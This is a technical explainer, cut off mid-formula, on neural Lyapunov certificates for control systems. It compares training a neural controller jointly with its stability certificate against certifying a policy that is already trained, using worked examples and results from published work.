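# Training a neural controller together with its Lyapunov certificate, or certifying a controller already trained

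## What a Lyapunov certificate proves, and two ways to ask for one

A Lyapunov certificate is a function that proves a controlled system settles at its target. It assigns a number to every state of the system. The number is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases as the system moves. The function is usually compared to energy. A pendulum with friction loses energy as it swings, so we can tell, without working out its path, that it must come to rest. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the method in 1892, and control engineers still use it for systems whose equations they cannot solve.

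Finding a Lyapunov function has always been the hard part. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) note in their survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* that general numerical methods for constructing certificates emerged only in the preceding decade, more than a century after the theory. Neural networks are now used as controllers for vehicles, robot arms and power systems. They are also used as certificates, because they can represent a much wider range of functions than the polynomials engineers used before. An engineer who wants a neural controller with a proof of stability can either train the controller and its certificate together or look for a certificate that fits a controller already trained.

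### The closed loop and the Lyapunov conditions

Digital controllers act at intervals, so we model time in steps. At step t the system is in a state xₜ, a list of numbers such as a pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The controller (in machine learning, the policy) is a rule π that maps the state to an action uₜ = π(xₜ), such as a motor torque. The dynamics f then give the next state, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ). Together, the system and controller form the closed loop, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)).

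The target must be an equilibrium of the closed loop, meaning that a system that starts there stays there. An unmodified neural controller may not satisfy this, since it could output anything at the target. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) make the target an equilibrium by subtracting the network's output at the target from its output at every state, then adding the action that keeps the system at the target.

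Put the target at the origin. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, prove the discrete-time form of Lyapunov's theorem. It concerns a continuous function V that satisfies these conditions in some region around the target:

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other state x;
- V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every state x other than the target.

If such a V exists, the target is asymptotically stable, which means that trajectories that start close enough to it stay close and converge to it. The second line is the decrease condition. Yang and colleagues strengthen it slightly by requiring V to fall by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step, so that V(xₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − κ)V(xₜ). With κ = 0.1, V drops below one percent of its starting value within 44 steps.

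If convergence is guaranteed only from states "close enough" to the target, an engineer can't tell whether a drone will recover from a particular tilt. That depends on the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target. Engineers can rarely compute this region exactly, so they pick a region of interest, usually a box B of states around the target, and try to prove convergence from as much of B as possible.

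Checking the decrease condition throughout B does not prove that all of B is safe, because a trajectory can leave the box while V is still falling, and the condition has not been checked outside it. The proof covers only a sublevel set, S = {x in B : V(x) < ρ}, with the threshold ρ low enough that one step from S never lands outside B. From any state in S, the next state is in B and has a smaller V, still below ρ, so it is also in S. Repeating the argument shows that the trajectory never leaves S. V shrinks by the factor 1 − κ at every step, so it tends to zero. Since V is continuous and is zero only at the target, the state tends to the target. S therefore lies inside the region of attraction, and once the proof is complete it is the certified region. A small certified region may mean that the controller is weak, or only that the certificate fits the controller badly.

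The requirement about landing outside B is easy to overlook because in continuous time a trajectory has to cross a set's boundary to leave it, whereas in discrete time it can jump over. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) handles this by computing the lowest value of V on the ring of states just outside the box that are reachable in one step from inside. It certifies only states whose V is lower than that value. Such a state cannot jump into the ring, since V would have to rise.

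The choice of S also affects how large a region one can certify. Yang and colleagues give a small example with two state variables, each of which shrinks by a tenth per step, and V equal to the squared distance from the target. Earlier methods kept only the largest sublevel set that fits inside the box. In this example, that set is a circle covering about 79 percent of a square. The whole square is invariant, and intersecting a larger sublevel set with the box certifies all of it.

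### Where trained policies come from

Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. The designer assigns a cost ℓ(x, u) to each step, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to lower the total ℓ(x₀, u₀) + γℓ(x₁, u₁) + γ²ℓ(x₂, u₂) + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. The policy usually acts partly at random during training. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, point out that only the mode of the policy is used after training, so it can be treated as a deterministic function. Lowering the discounted total does not require the closed loop to converge, so whether it does is still unknown when training ends.

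Imitation learning trains a network to output an expert's action at each recorded state. The expert may be a human operator or a planning program too slow to run on the machine itself. Even with a good expert, the trained controller may be unstable because its errors can compound. A slightly wrong action leads to a state the expert never visited, and there the next action may be worse. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces this observation back to 1988, when imitation learning began. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run even when the dynamics are stable both with and without feedback.

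### What a verifier adds to testing

One can test a candidate V by sampling a million states and checking the decrease condition at each. Dawson and colleagues stress that even if every sample passes, this is only statistical evidence, since the condition may fail between samples. A verifier is a program that proves the condition holds for every state in a region. Some verifiers translate the problem into logical constraints or integer programs. Others compute verified bounds, which are limits that a network's output provably cannot exceed on a given box of inputs.

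Branch-and-bound splits a region wherever the bound is too loose, then bounds each piece again. Suppose the change in V over one step is −0.75x₁² + 2x₁x₂ − 2x₂², and take the box where x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0.5 and 1. Bounding each term separately gives an upper bound of −0.1875 + 2 − 0.5 = 1.3125. Because this bound is positive, it does not prove that V decreases, even though the true maximum on the box is about −0.17. If we divide the box into a hundred squares with sides of 0.05, the same method gives a negative upper bound on every square, which proves that V decreases throughout the box.

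*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used program of this kind. It starts from the expression to be proved positive and works backwards through the certificate, the dynamics and the controller, replacing each nonlinear operation with straight lines that lie above and below it. This gives a single linear function that lies below the whole expression on the box and whose minimum is easy to compute. Because the lines keep track of how the terms depend on one another, the bounds are much tighter than those from the term-by-term arithmetic above. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The program returns "verified", "falsified" (with a state that violates the condition) or, if time runs out, "unknown", which is not evidence that the loop is unstable.

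Verification is awkward at the target because the change in V is zero there, so no strict inequality can hold. Many methods therefore leave out a small ball around it. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) shows that if V falls by at least a fixed amount ζ per step outside the ball, a trajectory starting at x₀ in the certified region must reach the ball within about V(x₀)/ζ steps, and under further smoothness conditions it stays near the target afterwards. That is nearly always good enough in practice, though Ledesma Martin and Pauli note that it does not establish asymptotic stability. Any such proof also applies only to the equations f, and a real machine with delays or unmodelled forces may depart from them.

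Violations can also guide training. In counterexample-guided training, a learner adjusts a network's weights to reduce violations of the Lyapunov conditions on a set of states. A search procedure then finds new states where the conditions fail and adds them to the set, and the learner starts again. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, search with a constraint solver. When the solver finds no violation, training ends with a proof that none exists outside a tiny ball around the target. Solvers are slow, so Yang and colleagues search by following gradients towards the worst violation, which is faster but can miss violations. They run the full verifier only after training. Wu and colleagues combine both searches, using the exact solver when the gradient search finds no violation.

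### The two questions

The two approaches differ in whether the learner in that loop adjusts only the weights of V or also those of the controller.

In fixed-policy certification, the engineer holds the policy π constant and searches a chosen class of functions for a V that satisfies the Lyapunov conditions for π. In joint training, the engineer searches for V and π together. Yang and colleagues formulate joint training as choosing V and π to maximize the volume of the certified region, subject to the Lyapunov conditions. Another option is to use a control Lyapunov function, which some admissible action can always make decrease, and compute the control directly from it.

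According to Dawson and colleagues, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause gave one of the first practical neural methods in 2018, which assumed a given controller, and Chang and colleagues were the first to optimize controller and certificate jointly. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) treat certifying a given controller and training it jointly with its certificate as separate problems. They study systems with random disturbances that must reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states, but their reasoning also applies here. They take up the joint problem because existing policies often fail certification, and the engineer must then retrain and try again with little guidance on what to change.

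If π belongs to the class of controllers being searched, any certificate for π also solves the joint problem, so the joint problem has a solution whenever the fixed-controller problem does. But that solution may use a different controller, in which case it does not show whether π is stable. A failed search for a certificate is harder to interpret, because the loop may be unstable, the class of V may not contain a certificate, or the training or the verifier may have failed to find or confirm one that exists.

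### One system, two controllers

A system with two state variables separates these possibilities. Let

x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ + u, x₂′ = 0.5x₂,

where the prime marks the value at the next step. Take the controller that does nothing, u = 0. The loop is linear, and as Bof and colleagues show, a linear loop converges from everywhere exactly when all the eigenvalues of its matrix are below 1 in absolute value. Here both are 0.5, so the controller is stable.

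The squared distance to the target, V = x₁² + x₂², fails the decrease condition even though the loop converges. From the state (0, 1) the system moves to (2, 0.5), and V rises from 1 to 4.25. This happens because x₂ feeds into x₁ before it dies away, which carries the state away from the target for a while. Giving x₂ more weight accounts for this. With V = x₁² + 8x₂², the change over one step is −0.75x₁² + 2x₁x₂ − 2x₂², the expression from the branch-and-bound calculation. It equals −0.75(x₁ − (4/3)x₂)² − (2/3)x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the target, so this V certifies the same controller on the whole plane.

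The other option is to change the controller. Setting u = −2x₂ removes the coupling, so at each step both variables halve and the simple V falls to a quarter of its value. Unlike the first controller, this one uses control effort.

| Step | State, u = 0 | x₁² + x₂², u = 0 | x₁² + 8x₂², u = 0 | x₁² + x₂², u = −2x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 6 | 0.25 |
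| 2 | (2, 0.25) | 4.06 | 4.5 | 0.063 |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.125) | 2.27 | 2.38 | 0.016 |
| 4 | (1, 0.063) | 1.004 | 1.03 | 0.004 |

So the first failure came from allowing only multiples of x₁² + x₂² as certificates, since none of them works for u = 0. Bof and colleagues prove that every stable linear loop has a quadratic certificate, which can be found by adding up the squared distances from the target along the whole future trajectory. For this loop the sum is roughly 1.33x₁² + 3.56x₁x₂ + 13.19x₂². Nonlinear loops have no similarly small class that always contains a certificate. Chang and colleagues cite results showing that some very simple systems converge from every starting point but have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree, which is one of their reasons for using neural networks instead.

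The example also shows the range of solutions open to each search. The function x₁² + cx₂² certifies the do-nothing controller when c is above 64/9, about 7.1. The controller u = −kx₂ gives a stable loop for every k, because k changes only how strongly x₂ feeds into x₁, but the simple V certifies it only for k between 1.25 and 2.75. Joint training restricted to the simple V would have to move k into that interval, whereas a joint search that could also vary c might leave k at zero.

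## The case for training controller and certificate together

In the two-variable example, any k that brings the state to the target will do, so an engineer can choose k = 2 over k = 0 for its simpler proof. The case for joint training applies the same reasoning to neural networks. Many controllers can hold a drone level, but only some have a certificate that training can find and a verifier can check, and the engineer is free to choose one of these.

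Any certificate for a fixed controller in the search class also solves the joint problem, so the best region a joint search could certify is at least as large as the best region for that controller. Joint training can also respond to a counterexample by either reshaping V near the offending state or changing the action there. If the trajectory from that state diverges, no V can certify a region that includes that state, and only a new action will help.

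Neither advantage guarantees that training finds a good controller and certificate. Ledesma Martin and Pauli report that joint training from random weights often fails to converge, so most methods start from a controller that already works.

### From linear controllers to neural ones

Chang and colleagues worked in continuous time, where the decrease condition requires V̇, the rate of change of V along the trajectory, to be negative. Their loss adds V(0)² to the average, over sampled states, of

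max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x)).

Every term in the loss is zero for a true Lyapunov function. Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the candidate Lyapunov function V and the controller together. The controllers were almost always linear and started from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical controller computed from a linear approximation of the dynamics near the target. On tasks such as balancing a pendulum upright, joint training enlarged the region of attraction by 300 to 600 percent compared with LQR.

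Two years later, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) presented the first neural controller with a neural certificate in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*. They built the controller, V and the model of the dynamics from piecewise linear networks. This makes the change in V over one step piecewise linear too, so an integer-programming solver can find its exact maximum over a box. They tested the approach on a planar quadrotor, a drone confined to a vertical plane, with six state variables. In simulations from 10,000 random starting states, the neural controller reached the target from 9,996 and LQR from 8,078, and LQR never succeeded where the network failed. In the failures they examined, LQR had commanded more thrust than the rotors could produce. The comparison is evidence of the controller's quality, but the proof doesn't cover all of it, because some of the starting states lay outside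 the box the solver had checked.

Wu and colleagues removed the need for a neural model of the dynamics. They divided the box into cells, bounded the true equations above and below by linear functions on each cell, and gave the solver those bounds. For a vehicle steering along a circular path, the region they certified had an average area of about 9, against 1.8 for the best alternative they tried. They were also the first to certify a controller automatically for the cartpole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, with four state variables, though the certified region had an average volume of only 0.021 in a box of volume 16.

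### Meeting some conditions by construction

The method of Yang and colleagues came next. It begins by choosing the form of the networks so that some of the Lyapunov conditions hold whatever the weights are. With the target at the origin, the controller is

π(x) = clamp(φ(x) − φ(0) + u\*, u_min, u_max),

where φ is the network, u\* is the action that holds the system at the target, and the clamp cuts off any action beyond the motor's limits. Since the clamp is part of the controller, the proof takes the motor's limits into account. The other terms are the correction described earlier, which keeps the target an equilibrium throughout training.

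In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that the path-following controller in Chang and colleagues' published code always outputs zero at the target. A vehicle on a circular path has to keep its wheels turned, so the target was not an equilibrium and the guarantee was void. None of the networks they tested from the release of a later continuous-time method gave the right action at the target either.

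Yang and colleagues use two forms of V. The neural form is

V(x) = |φ_V(x) − φ_V(0)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)x‖₁,

where φ_V is a second network, R is a matrix that training adjusts, ε is a small positive number, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The first term is zero at the target and can't be negative. The matrix εI + RᵀR never sends a nonzero x to zero, so the second term is positive everywhere else. Dai and colleagues had used a similar expression without the absolute value around the network term, so their solver still had to check that V was positive. The other form is quadratic, V(x) = xᵀ(εI + RᵀR)x, and is positive for the same reason. In both cases only the decrease condition and the requirement to stay in the box remain to be proved.

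A neural V can take more shapes, but Yang and colleagues find that a quadratic V is often easier to train, and they use one for the quadrotor. More recent results are mixed. Ledesma Martin and Pauli tried a network whose output always lies between two quadratic functions. On a pendulum it certified an average area of 132, against 60 for a plain quadratic. On path tracking the two were close at first (13.6 against 12.1), but when the verifier extended the checked box outwards without retraining, the plain quadratic certified a much larger area, 56 against 24.

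### Requiring decrease only inside the certified region

Chang, Dai, Wu and their colleagues all required V to decrease throughout the box B. They then took the largest sublevel set that fits inside B as the certified region. Yang and colleagues ask for less. For every x in B, at least one of the following must hold:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x lies outside the certified region;
- V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and f(x, π(x)) is in B.

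This is the previous section's definition of the certified region S, rewritten as a condition on the whole box, the only kind of region the verifier accepts.

The example from the previous section shows the gain. There, V is the squared distance from the target, and the state shrinks by a tenth per step on the square from −1 to 1. The older method stops at ρ = 1, the smallest value of V on the edge of the square, and certifies only a disc. But the state (0.9, 0.9), where V = 1.62, moves to (0.81, 0.81), which is still in the square, and V drops to 1.31. The same happens everywhere in the square, so we can raise ρ above 2, the value of V at the corners, and certify the whole square, an area of 4.

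The difference grows quickly with the number of state variables. In a six-dimensional version of the example, the largest ball that fits inside the cube fills about 8 percent of it, while the newer condition still certifies the whole cube.

The older condition can also make a certificate impossible. Take a closed loop with one state variable x, whose next value is x′ = 0.5x + 0.5x³, on the box from −1.2 to 1.2. The state x = 1 stays at 1, so no function V can decrease there and the older condition fails. With V = x² and ρ = 0.81, the newer condition holds, because every nonzero state between −0.9 and 0.9 moves closer to zero. An engineer using the older method would have to guess in advance that the box must stop short of 1. A motor with limited torque can create extra resting points like this, where gravity balances the motor's maximum torque.

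Yang and colleagues ran into this difficulty with the planar quadrotor. When they required V to decrease on the whole box, the gradient search could always find counterexamples during training, so there was no point in running the verifier. Under the new condition, training succeeded and the verifier completed the proof. Dai and colleagues had reported meeting the older condition on almost the same box, though with a neural V and a neural approximation of the dynamics, so it may not be impossible to meet for such a drone. To separate the effect of the condition from that of training, Yang and colleagues also took pendulum and path-tracking networks trained with the code of Wu and colleagues, left the weights unchanged, and certified larger regions by checking the new condition.

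### Turning the condition into a loss

To train on this condition, Yang and colleagues measure how badly a state violates it. Let F(x) = V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x), where x′ is the next state. F is positive when V fails to fall fast enough. Let H(x′) be the distance by which the next state lies outside the box, summed over the coordinates. The loss at x is

L(x) = max(0, min(max(0, F(x)) + c₀H(x′), ρ − V(x))),

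where c₀ is a positive weight. If x is outside the certified region, ρ − V(x) is zero or negative and the loss is zero. If x is inside, the loss is zero only when V falls fast enough and the next state stays in the box.

In the one-variable loop above, with κ = 0.1, the resting point x = 1 has V = 1 and F = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If ρ = 1.21, then ρ − V = 0.21, and the loss is the smaller of F and ρ − V, which is 0.1. If ρ = 0.81, the point is outside the region and the loss is zero.

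Training can lower this loss in two ways. It can make V fall faster at x, which usually means a better controller, or it can raise V(x) above ρ, which pushes x out of the certified region. When x is only just inside the region, the second term is smaller, and gradient descent acts on it alone. Training could therefore satisfy every condition by shrinking the region to almost nothing. Yang and colleagues set ρ to a fixed multiple of the smallest value of V on the edge of the box, so scaling V up does not shrink the region. But V could still become steep in most directions and leave only a thin region.

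They counter this with a second term. They choose candidate states x₁, x₂, … that they want the region to cover, and add

Σ max(0, V(xᵢ)/ρ − 1).

A candidate inside the region adds nothing, and one where V is 1.5ρ adds 0.5. Scattered candidates would pull the region in conflicting directions, so Yang and colleagues first pick states where the LQR controller's Lyapunov function has the same value. These states form an evenly shaped shell around the target. Once the region has reached a reasonable size, they can pick states just outside it. Chang and colleagues had already used a simpler term that ties the growth of V to the distance from the target.

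The enlarging term makes a tiny region less likely but doesn't rule it out, and the cartpole result of Wu and colleagues shows how small a valid region can be. Any report of a stability proof should therefore include the certified volume.

### Searching for violations and completing the proof

Each round of training has three stages. In the first, the program sets ρ by running gradient descent from many points on the edge of the box to find the smallest value of V there, then multiplying that value by a factor γ. If γ is above 1, the sublevel set can extend past the box. In the second stage, the program samples states inside the box, moves each one uphill on the loss L, pulling it back whenever it leaves the box, and adds the resulting states to the training set. In the third, it adjusts the weights of V and the controller by gradient descent on the total loss, which includes a penalty on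 large weights that makes the later proof easier. Training starts with a small box and gradually enlarges it.

This search can miss violations, but it takes little enough computation to produce large batches of them, and quantity seems to matter more than exactness. When Wu and colleagues replaced their gradient search with the exact solver on path tracking, the share of successful runs fell from 100 to 10 percent. Dai and colleagues used an exact solver throughout, and their training on accumulated counterexamples timed out after five days on a drone with 12 state variables. They suspect that the networks overfitted to the few counterexamples available. They succeeded on that drone with a different scheme, which directly reduces the single worst violation.

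The proof comes after training. The verifier checks the condition on the whole box for an estimated ρ. If the check succeeds, the program multiplies ρ by a fixed factor until a check fails; if it fails, the program divides ρ until a check succeeds. The program then bisects between the proven level and the unproven one until the gap is small enough. Bisection works because lowering ρ only removes states from the region, so a proof for one ρ also covers every smaller ρ. For the pendulum and path tracking, the regions that Yang and colleagues certified this way contain those of all the earlier methods they compared.

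Because the controller and its certificate learn from the same loss, both might fit the training states so that V falls there but rises elsewhere. This doesn't undermine the proof of stability, which doesn't rely on the training loss. The verifier takes only the final weights, the dynamics, the box and ρ, and checks every state, whether or not it appeared in training. Training can use an incomplete search because the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the engineer found V.

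The verifier still has to check the right statement. Wu and colleagues reported a certificate for PVTOL, a model of a vertical take-off aircraft with six state variables. They meant to leave only a small box around the target out of the check, where every coordinate is below 0.1 in absolute value. Yang and colleagues found that the code left out every state where *any* coordinate is below 0.1. If each coordinate ranges from −1 to 1, that is about 47 percent of the volume instead of a millionth. After Wu and colleagues corrected the code, Yang and colleagues could not get training on this system to finish.

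### Learning where the true boundary lies

Yang and colleagues still have to choose a box before training, and a poor choice limits the result. The two-stage method of Li and colleagues, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, lets the box grow during training. It works in continuous time and relies on a theorem of Vladimir Zubov. An ordinary Lyapunov function can certify part of the region of attraction, but its values don't tell us where the region ends. Zubov's theorem describes a function W that is zero at the target, stays below 1 inside the region of attraction and approaches 1 at its boundary. It must also satisfy

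Ẇ(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)),

where Ψ is positive away from the target. If such a W exists on a set, that set is exactly the region of attraction.

One way to build W is to add up the distance from the target along the whole future trajectory, raised to a power p, and squash the total into the range from 0 to 1:

W(x₀) = tanh(a∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖^p dt).

A trajectory that never converges has an infinite total, so W = 1. For the system ẋ = −x + x³, which converges from anywhere between −1 and 1, taking a = 1 and p = 2 gives W(x) = x²/(2 − x²). This is 0.14 at x = 0.5 and 0.96 at x = 0.99, and it reaches 1 at the boundary. Simulating every trajectory to the end would be slow, so Li and colleagues simulate only a short stretch of each and use the network's own estimate of W for the rest.

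In the first stage, a network V learns to approximate W while the controller learns to make V fall. Because V estimates where the boundary is, the program can draw training states from both sides of it. Li and colleagues explain that training only on outside states risks collapsing the region, while inside states alone give no signal to enlarge it. Uniform random sampling does not provide the right mixture in high dimensions. For the cartpole, the final region fills less than 1 percent of the training box, so nearly every random state falls outside. The program also periodically simulates trajectories from the current region and enlarges the box to contain every state on the trajectories that converge. The second stage removes the remaining violations by counterexample-guided training, with a penalty that keeps the level sets from moving far.

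Both stages were necessary on the cartpole. The full method produced a proof in every run. The first stage alone produced controllers that converged from every sampled start, but their certificates failed the gradient search. Neither the second stage alone nor both stages with random sampling ever produced a controller that passed the simulation test.

The table gives average region sizes as Li and colleagues report them. They reran the method of Yang and colleagues for the comparison.

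| System (state variables) | Wu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Evidence for the Li result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor (2) | 61 | 71 | 2,947 | Proof |
| Pendulum, weak motor (2) | – | 217 | 1,169 | Proof |
| Path tracking, wide steering range (2) | 9 | 24 | 122 | Proof |
| Cartpole (4) | 0.021 | – | 306 | Proof |
| Planar quadrotor (6) | – | 2.3 | 6.6 million | Gradient search found no violation |
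| Full quadrotor (12) | – | – | 1.2 billion | Sampled trajectories converged |

Li and colleagues report regions 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods. The top figure is for the planar quadrotor, where they proved only that trajectories cannot leave a smaller set around the target, not that they converge. Yang and colleagues had a full proof for their much smaller region. On the full quadrotor, a longer search still found violations of the Lyapunov condition, although more than a million simulated trajectories all converged. Across all their results with a proof, including some that the table leaves out, the gains over the best earlier method are still impressive, ranging from a little over twofold to 330-fold.

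The pendulum rows also show that joint training can fall far short of the best available controller and certificate. A controller that respects the weak motor's limit also respects the strong motor's, so the strong motor should permit a region at least as large. Yet the method of Yang and colleagues certified a region of 71 with the strong motor and 217 with the weak one. Either training or the choice of box kept the strong-motor runs well below what was possible.

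### The dynamics must be known

The remaining objection is that these methods require equations for the system. In joint training, the verifier uses the equations f in the proof, and gradient descent differentiates V(f(x, π(x))) through f to compute how a change in the action would change V. Much of reinforcement learning only requires running the system or a simulator and recording the rewards.

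Dai and colleagues found that a certificate proved for an approximation of f may not hold for the original equations. Their neural model of the 12-variable drone had about a hundred times the error of their other models, because a more accurate network would have been too big for the solver. V always fell in simulations with the neural model, but it sometimes rose in simulations with the original equations, so the proof could not explain why the drone still converged.

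A sufficiently accurate model can close this gap. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) first trains a network to approximate the dynamics, then certifies V on that network with a margin. Suppose V falls at a rate of at least β under the learned model, and the slope of V never exceeds M. A model error below β/M at every state changes that rate by less than β, so V also falls under the true dynamics. This error bound is hard to establish at states the data do not cover. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) continues this work with a solver-checked certificate for a controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height.

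Another option is to keep the equations and allow for a bounded disturbance w at each step. In their 2026 tutorial on the verifier, Li and colleagues replace the decrease condition with V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w), where ψ(w) measures the disturbance and never exceeds a limit ν. If V(x) is at most ρ, then V(x′) is at most (1 − κ)ρ + ν, which stays within ρ if ν ≤ κρ. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the proof holds for ψ(w) up to 0.1. If the disturbance persists, the proof still shows that the state stays in the region, but not that it reaches the target. The engineer must also justify ν from knowledge of the real machine, because the verifier does not check it.

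## The case for certifying a policy that is already trained

Joint training usually starts from a working controller and changes it until its stability can be proved. An engineer who is happy with the controller may prefer to leave it alone and look for a certificate that fits. The argument for this is that good policies already exist, they were trained with rewards that cover more than stability, and converse Lyapunov theorems guarantee that every asymptotically stable loop has a Lyapunov function.

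### Policies worth keeping

Gymnasium, a standard collection of test problems for reinforcement learning, includes a pendulum whose motor has only a fifth of the torque needed to hold it horizontal. The controller has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up speed before it can reach the top, which common reinforcement learning algorithms learn to do. Long and colleagues point out that earlier joint training typically produced proofs only for a small neighbourhood of the upright position, which leaves out most of the swing. The two-stage method of Li and colleagues has since certified much larger regions for pendulums with weak motors, so this is now a weaker reason to certify a policy that is already trained.

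Certifying a finished policy also lets the engineer train it in any way. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a solver takes the trained policy and a property to prove, and returns a guarantee or a counterexample. The engineer can switch to a better training algorithm without changing the solver.

The two-variable system from the first section illustrates the premise about rewards. There, the controller u = −2x₂ has a simple proof, and the controller u = 0 saves effort. Suppose each step adds a penalty of x₁² + x₂² + ru², where r is the weight on effort. Starting from (0, 1), the total penalty is 13.19 for u = 0 and 1.33 + 5.33r for u = −2x₂, so doing nothing is better once r exceeds about 2.2. The Lyapunov conditions don't contain r, so a joint search that favours the simpler proof would then choose the controller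 with the higher penalty. The engineer can add r to the training loss, but must then decide how much extra penalty to accept for an easier proof. With a policy that is already trained, the reward has already settled how the system should behave, and the engineer only has to find a proof.

### What a converse theorem grants

A Lyapunov certificate proves that a closed loop is stable, and converse theorems give conditions under which a stable loop must have a certificate. In discrete time, if the next state depends continuously on the current state and the target is asymptotically stable, then there is a continuous function V on the whole region of attraction that is zero at the target and, everywhere else, is positive and decreases at every step. Neural controllers with the usual activation functions are continuous, so they meet the continuity condition whenever the dynamics are continuous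 too.

For loops that converge quickly, the sum of squared distances that certifies a stable linear loop works here too. With x(t) as the state t steps after x, it is

V(x) = ‖x(0)‖² + ‖x(1)‖² + ‖x(2)‖² + …

One step later, the first term drops out of the sum, so V falls by ‖x(0)‖². Slow convergence can make this sum infinite. In the loop x′ = x − x³, a small starting value shrinks roughly like 1/√(2t), so the squares add up like 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + …, which grows without limit. Summing fourth powers instead gives a finite total, and the general proof likewise uses a measure of distance that shrinks fast enough to keep the sum finite.

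The theorem also implies that a neural certificate exists if we leave out a small ball around the target. On a closed and bounded part of the region outside that ball, V falls by at least some fixed amount m at each step. If another function differs from V by less than m/2 everywhere, its change over a step differs from V's by less than m, so it falls too. Networks can approximate any continuous function this closely on a closed and bounded set, so some network is a certificate there.

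But the theorem doesn't limit the size of that network, or guarantee that training will find it or that a verifier will finish checking it. The formula for V doesn't help much, because computing it requires the whole future trajectory, which we wanted to avoid. The theorem also applies only if the loop is asymptotically stable, and Long and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning policies often settle near the target instead of at it. For such a policy, no function can keep decreasing all the way to the target, so the decrease condition has to leave out a ball around it.

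Researchers are trying to automate the search for simpler certificates. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery*, train a transformer to propose formulas, and a second program looks for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions. They report results on systems with up to ten dimensions, including Lyapunov functions new to the control literature. *LLM2Cert* (2026) has a language model propose certificates and uses a constraint solver or the proof assistant Lean to check them. Formulas are easier to verify than networks, but if the policy is a network, the verifier still has to analyze it as part of the closed loop.

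A cruder option is to truncate the infinite sum. Let W(x) be the sum of the first N terms. Over one step, W changes by ‖x(N)‖² − ‖x(0)‖², so it falls whenever the system is closer to the target N steps later. For the do-nothing controller, N = 5 is enough, because after five steps the squared distance is at most 39 percent of its starting value, from any state. Four steps are too few, because the squared distance from (0, 1) is then 1.004, slightly above its starting value of 1. The drawback is that the verifier has to bound an expression containing N copies of the dynamics and the policy, with each copy's output used as the next one's input.

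### From the value function to a certificate

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate a sum of this kind. Alongside the policy, they train a network to approximate the value function J(x), which is the total discounted cost that the policy incurs from x. If the cost were undiscounted and positive away from the target, J would be a Lyapunov function wherever it is finite, because it would fall at each step by that step's cost.

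Discounting changes this. Write ℓ for the stage cost at x and x′ for the next state. The Bellman equation splits the total cost into the cost now and the discounted cost from the next state on:

J(x) = ℓ + γJ(x′).

Subtracting both sides from J(x′) gives

J(x′) − J(x) = (1 − γ)J(x′) − ℓ.

So J falls only where ℓ exceeds (1 − γ)J(x′). This threshold is a weighted average of all future stage costs, because J(x′) sums those costs with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − γ). J falls when the present stage cost is above that average and rises when it is below. If a pendulum's cost depended only on its angle, J could rise as the pendulum passed the top too fast to stop, because the present cost would be small and the costs of another full swing would lie ahead.

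Whether J is a Lyapunov function for the do-nothing controller depends on γ, even though γ doesn't change the controller or its trajectories. Suppose the stage cost is x₁² + x₂². With γ = 0.9, J rises from 10.76 to 10.85 on the first step from (0, 1), so it isn't a Lyapunov function. With γ = 0.95, it falls from 11.92 to 11.49 on that step, and it falls from every other state as well.

A small correction rescues the first case. With γ = 0.9, the function J + 0.2x₂² falls everywhere except at the target. Long and colleagues build on this idea. They keep the learned value function and train a second network φ, the residual, to correct it:

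V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + β‖x‖².

Like the neural V of Yang and colleagues, this function is zero at the target and positive elsewhere for any weights. Learned value functions satisfy the Bellman equation only approximately. The error matters most near the target, where ℓ is so small that a slight error in J can turn a fall into a rise. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) applies the same idea to random systems, where the certificate only has to fall on average.

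### Letting the certificate rise for a while

Even with a residual, a function that falls at every step may be hard to find for a policy that swings a pendulum away from the top in order to reach it. Long and colleagues therefore use a multi-step certificate, which looks M steps ahead. It must satisfy

(1/M)[σ₁(x)V(x(1)) + … + σ_M(x)V(x(M))] < V(x),

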